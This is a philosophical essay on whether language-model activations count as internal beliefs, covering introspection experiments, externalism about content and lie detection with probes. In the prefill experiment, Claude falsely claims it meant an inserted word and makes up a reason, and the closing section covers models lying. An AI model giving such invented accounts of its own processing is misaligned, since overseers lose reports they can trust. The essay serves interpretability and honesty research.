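Researchers often call activations a model's internal states, and some also speak of its internal beliefs. Mendozza and Søgaard put the claim in their title, *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. Readers may take "internal" to mean that activations are located in the network, that they lie on the causal path from prompt to reply, that the model has a special way of knowing about them, or that they are intrinsic to it. The first two are clearly true of activations, but the other two are much more doubtful.

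### Location and causal position

The word "internal" accurately describes two facts about Claude's activations. While Claude writes a reply to Anna, the activations are electrical charges in a machine's chips, and she sees only the text. They also help produce the text, as steering experiments confirm.

Such a word is useful because activations can contain things that never reach the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Claude Opus 4.1 to copy out a sentence while "thinking about" something unrelated, such as aquariums. As Claude wrote the sentence, its activations resembled a vector associated with aquariums. The resemblance was weaker when Claude was told *not* to think about them, but still slightly above normal. By the last layer, the resemblance had faded to normal, so it had practically no effect on the words Claude wrote.

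But a state can be internal in both of these senses without being anything like a belief. A network also computes numbers that affect where it puts a comma, and these are just as much inside it and a cause of its output.

### Does a model have special access to its activations?

We usually have to ask people what they are thinking, but anyone who runs an open language model can save every number it computes. Outsiders can't do this with Claude, but only because its developer, Anthropic, doesn't publish the weights. If activations are private in the way thoughts seem to be, it must be because the model has its own way of detecting them.

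A fluent description of its thoughts would not establish this. Models learn from many texts in which people describe their thoughts, so they can produce similar descriptions whatever is going on in their activations. Lindsey therefore planted something in the activations and checked whether the model reported it:

1. Ask Claude to "Tell me about bread", and save its activations just before it replies. Subtract the average activations for the same request about other words. The result is a vector for "bread".
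2. In a new conversation, tell Claude that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and will do so on some trials. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
3. On some trials, add the "bread" vector at one layer during the question and the reply.
4. On control trials, add nothing.

A trial counted as a success only if Claude reported an injected thought before mentioning bread. Otherwise, Claude might have inferred the thought from what it had written, as any reader could.

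Lindsey tried 50 words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the vectors at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and at the best strength. Anthropic's public versions of Claude reported no injected thoughts in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The vectors might simply have made Claude more inclined to say yes, so Lindsey also injected them while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. Claude did not say yes more often.

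These results suggest that Claude's reports depended on its activations, and that the influence did not pass through its own text. Lindsey also wants evidence that a model registers a state before describing it. If we stimulate a network to make it likely to produce the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" without having registered anything. But a tendency to produce a particular word doesn't by itself lead a model to answer "Yes, I detect an injected thought". Lindsey regards such answers as indirect evidence and did not identify the mechanism behind them.

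The access was very limited. Claude missed the injected vector about four times out of five, even though the prompt told it what to look for. When asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", it suggested it had detected something in just 2 of 50 replies. It also added details nobody could check, such as that an injected thought felt "overly intense". A researcher with the list of 50 vectors would probably do far better by comparing each one with the activations. The two most capable models did best, though, and these figures are for 2025 models, so newer ones may do better.

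In a second experiment, Lindsey wrote part of Claude's reply for it. Claude was asked to read a sentence unrelated to bread and give the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey filled in "bread" as its answer. When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude normally called it an accident. If Lindsey then went back and injected the "bread" vector into the activations from *before* the word, Claude was more likely to say that it had meant it, and it made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect. So Claude's answer seems to depend partly on a stored trace of what it had been about to say.

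### Noticing a thought or noticing something odd?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argued in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026) that a model could pass the injection test just by detecting that something was odd. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and put sentences like "You can't stop thinking about sushi" in the prompt. A model with access to its activations as such should be able to tell these trials from injections.

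They couldn't run the test on Claude, so they used open models. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B both behaved much as Claude had when the only choices were "injected thought" and "nothing". But Llama also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt was strange. When they added a third choice for a manipulated prompt, Llama performed close to chance and Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened.

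Singh and colleagues also re-examined a claim about beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had tested whether models could monitor how strongly their activations represented an answer, such as Paris as the capital of France. They sorted the strengths into three levels, showed the models some examples, and asked them to predict the level for new questions. For the answer it had learned in training, Gemma predicted the correct level 48% of the time. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple probe on only the starting vectors for two of the names involved, before the network had processed anything. The probe was right 55–57% of the time, depending on which names were used. Gemma could therefore have made its predictions from the names, perhaps from how common they are, without monitoring its activations.

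Singh and colleagues' more general argument would apply even to a model that passed every test of this kind. A network uses its activations to decide whether a film review is favourable, but nobody calls this introspection. A question about an injected vector seems different because we can't answer it from the text. For the network, answering it is another calculation on activations, which are all it has to calculate with. They conclude that the apparent asymmetry comes from the observer's position, not the model's. They accept that the original test shows special access in a thin sense, since the text is the same with or without an injection. But they argue that introspection in the stronger sense requires a separate process whose subject is the network's own processing, and that researchers would have to find this process in the network's mechanism.

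The general argument is more convincing than the test with three choices. Someone with a tune in their head can know it is there without knowing whether they heard it in a shop or it came to them unprompted. Distinguishing an injection from a strange prompt likewise requires knowing what caused a state, not just that one is in it. Singh and colleagues themselves suspect that for any injection, some prompt would produce similar activations. If so, perhaps no model could always tell them apart.

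Uzay Macar and colleagues found a mechanism in Gemma that detects anomalies. Adding one learned vector raised the model's reports of injected concepts by about 75% but left most of the underlying processing unchanged. So how often a model reports an injection depends partly on how readily its training leads it to make such reports. None of this rules out introspection, but it gives us no reason to presume that a model's reports about its own states are correct, as we normally presume people's are.

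### What makes an activation about water?

Whether activations are intrinsic depends on whether we mean the numbers or what they represent. Any duplicate of a running network would contain the same numbers in the same roles. Chalmers suggests that a network's occurrent attitudes are in its activations, but this is a claim about the numbers and leaves open what gives them their content.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank customer, Lucie, whose mortgage application fails because a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550. Lucie wants to know what *makes* that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's 10 layers and roughly 150,000 connections, and lets her watch the numbers pass through them, but this doesn't answer her question. She learns more when she is told that the engineers trained the network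 on millions of old cases, adjusting it until its scores came close to those human assessors had given. With different training data, the same initial network might have ended up predicting people's politics or favourite films.

Cappelen and Dever contrast this with a short program that tests whether 5,009 is prime by trying to divide it by every smaller number from 2 up. We can see why the program's output is about being prime, because a prime number is one with no such divisor. Nothing comparable in SmartCredit's calculations connects them with credit. They conclude that we should look to an AI system's environment and social setting to find what fixes its contents, and that much research on interpreting networks looks in the wrong place.

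This goes too far if it means that the calculations don't matter. The training history may explain why a state is about credit instead of politics, but we need to look inside the network to find out whether any such state affects what the network does. Cappelen and Dever are right, though, that Lucie couldn't learn what the score was about from any list of weights.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply externalism to language models more directly. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks are not about anyone. But suppose Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads that sentence in an article and texts it to a friend. He has said something false about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about him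 is wrong, but his word "Peano" still refers to the mathematician because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

A language model's training text has the same kind of history. Some sceptics say that a model receives only strings of symbols, which can't by themselves connect it to the world. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people used those strings to talk about things, and this may be enough for the model's words to refer to those things too. They don't claim to have proved this, because a model might not belong to our linguistic community the way Luke does. They also discuss only whether a model's *words* refer, not whether its activations are beliefs.

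Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask what it takes for the vectors themselves to be about something in the world. According to Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), they require two things. The network's state must carry information about the thing through a causal chain, which may run through text, and the network must have a history of selection that gives the state the *function* of carrying that information. This resembles Dretske's and Millikan's accounts of animals, with training in place of evolution or learning. Rhee accepts the causal requirement but thinks it leaves out how a network uses the right information in the right context, such as treating "Paris" differently when the subject is Texas.

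### Two models with the same weights

A variation on Twin Earth illustrates what these views imply. Suppose engineers on Earth and on Twin Earth each train a language model on texts written before 1750, when nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to distinguish H2O from XYZ. By coincidence, the two collections match letter for letter. Both teams start with the same weights, use the same program, and feed in the texts in the same order, on machines that round numbers the same way.

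The two trained networks have exactly the same weights, so they compute the same activations when given the prompt "The lake is full of". But people who drank and swam in H2O wrote the texts on Earth, while people who had only ever encountered XYZ wrote those on Twin Earth. An externalist who thinks such histories give activations their content will say that the Earth network represents H2O and the Twin Earth network represents XYZ. The function-based account implies the same, because training selected the Earth network's states for carrying information that came from H2O, and the Twin Earth network's for carrying information that came from XYZ.

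No probe could detect this difference. A probe trained on one network would give the same outputs on the other, and steering would have the same effects on both. If the externalist is right, the content of an activation is not intrinsic to the network, even though the activation is inside it.

Internalists can resist this as they resist the original story. They may say that both networks represent any clear liquid that fills lakes, or that only the role of the vector matters, which the networks share. It also depends on what a theory requires for representation. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, go through five conditions that philosophers have proposed, and argue that language models meet all of them. One of their main examples is a small model that Li and colleagues trained on nothing but lists of moves in the board game Othello. The following table adds how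 each condition would apply to the imaginary pair:

| Condition | Some of the evidence | Would the two networks match? |
|---|---|---|
| States carry information about the world | Probes read the Othello board from activations with an error rate of 1.7% | No, since one carries information about H2O and the other about XYZ |
| States affect what the system does | Editing the activations for a square changes which moves the model predicts | Yes |
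| States take part in recognisable reasoning | A network learning a kind of arithmetic first memorised answers, then found a general method | Yes |
| The structure of the states mirrors the structure of the world | Activations for place names in Llama 2 form a rough map | Yes, if the planets have the same geography |
| A process of selection shaped the states | Training keeps changes to the weights that reduce errors | Both have such a history, but with different liquids in it |

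The second and third conditions are about what happens inside a network, so duplicates meet them equally. The others, including structure, also involve the world or the past. The map-like arrangement of the activations is intrinsic, but whether it matches anything depends on what is outside the network. Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that several different things may have the same structure. Some further fact must therefore determine which of them the network represents.

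### Are the outputs meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that neither of the imaginary models would mean anything by "water". Their argument is:

1. Words have meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models do not have such intentions.
3. So the outputs of language models have no meaning.

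For premise 1, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something caught in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they think she is talking about sports equipment. What she said still seems false, because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, since any string of sounds or letters could have meant something else.

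They allow the intentions to be implicit, so Sita doesn't have to think about meaning whenever she speaks. They still deny that language models have such intentions. One reason they give is that a model assigns the same vector to "bat" whatever the word means in the text. This is true only of the vector the model looks up at the start, since later layers adjust it to the context, as they do for "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan". Their stronger argument is that a set of vectors, like a set of words, could be interpreted in many ways. But the same is true of patterns of firing in Sita's brain, and they don't conclude that her thoughts are meaningless.

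Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reply directly to externalists. Saul Kripke, whose work inspired much of the externalist tradition, thought that someone who picks up a name must *intend* to use it for the same person as before. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you are no longer talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that some such intention may be necessary, but think it could be very slight, since young children refer to things without reflecting on language. Whether a model can have even a slight intention of this kind is an open question, closely related to whether it can have beliefs.

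Near the end of their paper, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a case like that of the two imaginary models. A community speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English and produces texts with the same statistics, but whose words have very different meanings. A model trained on those texts would plausibly learn the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on English. They infer that models respond to patterns in text and not to whether the text is intelligible. An externalist can agree and still hold that one model's words have English meanings and the other's have English* meanings. Oscar and Twin Oscar don't respond to the chemical difference between their liquids either, yet externalists hold that their words for those liquids differ in meaning.

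The activations might be meaningful even if the outputs are not. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of someone who reads French sentences aloud without understanding them. We could doubt whether those sentences mean anything when the reader says them, without doubting that the reader has beliefs.

### The same is true of brains

The externalist arguments were first made about people. If Oscar's brain state is about water only because of his history with water, externalists can't call a language model's states second-rate for also getting their content from outside the model. Cappelen and Dever stress that a person's brain, too, is a neural network too complicated for anyone to read contents off its wiring.

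People and text-only models do differ in how they are connected to things. Oscar drinks water, whereas the model is connected to water only through what people have written. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that an indirect causal connection is enough, since cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the activations. They add that a representation need not be caused by the thing it represents. A falling barometer represents a coming storm because low pressure causes both. Many newer models also take images as input, which makes their connection to cats more direct.

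What fixes content may still differ between people and machines. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) asks whether GPT-3's sentences get their meaning from the conventions of English or from the model's training on a huge archive of web pages, and suggests that a single explanation may not cover both people and AI systems. If so, we would have reason to work out which facts matter for machines, but their contents would be no less real than ours.

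### A settled opinion behind the words

The term "internal state" can also mislead readers about stability. Saying that a politician privately disagrees with a policy implies a fairly stable opinion behind the public statements, and readers may assume the same about a model whose "internal belief" differs from its reply.

In 2022, Murray Shanahan warned that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see language models as more like humans than they are. The models he had in mind mostly continued text. Goldstein and Levinstein describe more recent agents that split a programming task into steps, write and test code in several files, and try something else when a plan fails. A natural explanation of this behavior is that the agent believes one of the files contains a mistake.

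They still consider instability the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, since a small change to a prompt can produce very different behaviour. One reply is that each conversation creates a new agent with its own beliefs. Another is that a model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and gives different people different answers without changing its beliefs. The second reply assumes the stable beliefs that are in question, so it needs evidence from the activations. Researchers have found mixed evidence so far, including states that last only while a model is writing a particular answer.

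It is a mistake to assume that whatever we find inside a model must be what it really thinks, but we still have reasons to look. Alex Grzankowski has argued that how a system produces its answers matters to whether it is intelligent, so good answers alone can't show that it is. Block's look-up machine supports his argument. We also can't tell from behaviour whether Claude was representing aquariums while it copied out a sentence about something else.

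### What to write instead

A careful author can nearly always replace "internal belief" with a description of what somebody measured:

| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| The model internally believes that Paris is the capital of France | A probe classifies the statement as true from the model's activations, and changing those activations changes its answer |
| The model privately disagrees with its reply | While the model was writing the reply, a probe classified the claim as false |
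| The model noticed a thought in its mind | The model reported the injected vector on about 20% of trials |
| This activation means "water" | This activation pattern is stronger in texts where people are writing about water |

The longer versions make clear where the evidence comes from and leave open how long the state lasts. For general use, "activations" or "the network's representation" is often enough. "Internal" is harmless when it distinguishes something from the text, as in "the internal representation of aquariums did not affect the output". An author who wants to claim that a model has a belief should say which theory of belief the evidence satisfies, and whether the believer is the network, the conversation or a character.

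### Detecting lies

The choice of words matters in practice because developers want to know when a model is lying. People lie when they say something they believe to be false, so a lie detector has to find a mismatch between what a model says and what it believes.

Externalism about content causes little trouble here. Suppose both of the imaginary models write "water is never wet", and a probe classifies the statement as false. One model may represent H2O and the other XYZ, but each reply conflicts with the activations behind it in the same way. A researcher can find the conflict without knowing which planet the training texts came from, though the probe depends on people to label statements as true or false, who normally live in the same world as the people who wrote the training texts.

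The lack of special access is a bigger problem, because it makes asking the model an unreliable check. When Claude claimed to have meant the word "bread" and invented a reason, its answer was false but consistent with the altered activations. The answer looks more like an honest mistake than a lie, and a detector that searched for a conflict between the answer and the activations might find none.

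Assuming that a model has a settled opinion could lead to the opposite error. If a model's answers or a probe's results differ between two conversations, the model may have had no lasting view to misreport. A detector should therefore use activations from when the model makes the statement. Even then, the statement and the activations might conflict because the model is playing a character who sincerely believes the statement.

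If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, models can't strictly lie, because their outputs don't express any claims. Anna would still be misled if she read a false sentence about her tax return and believed it. A tool that warned her whenever the activations marked the sentence as false would help her, whether or not the model had a belief to hide.
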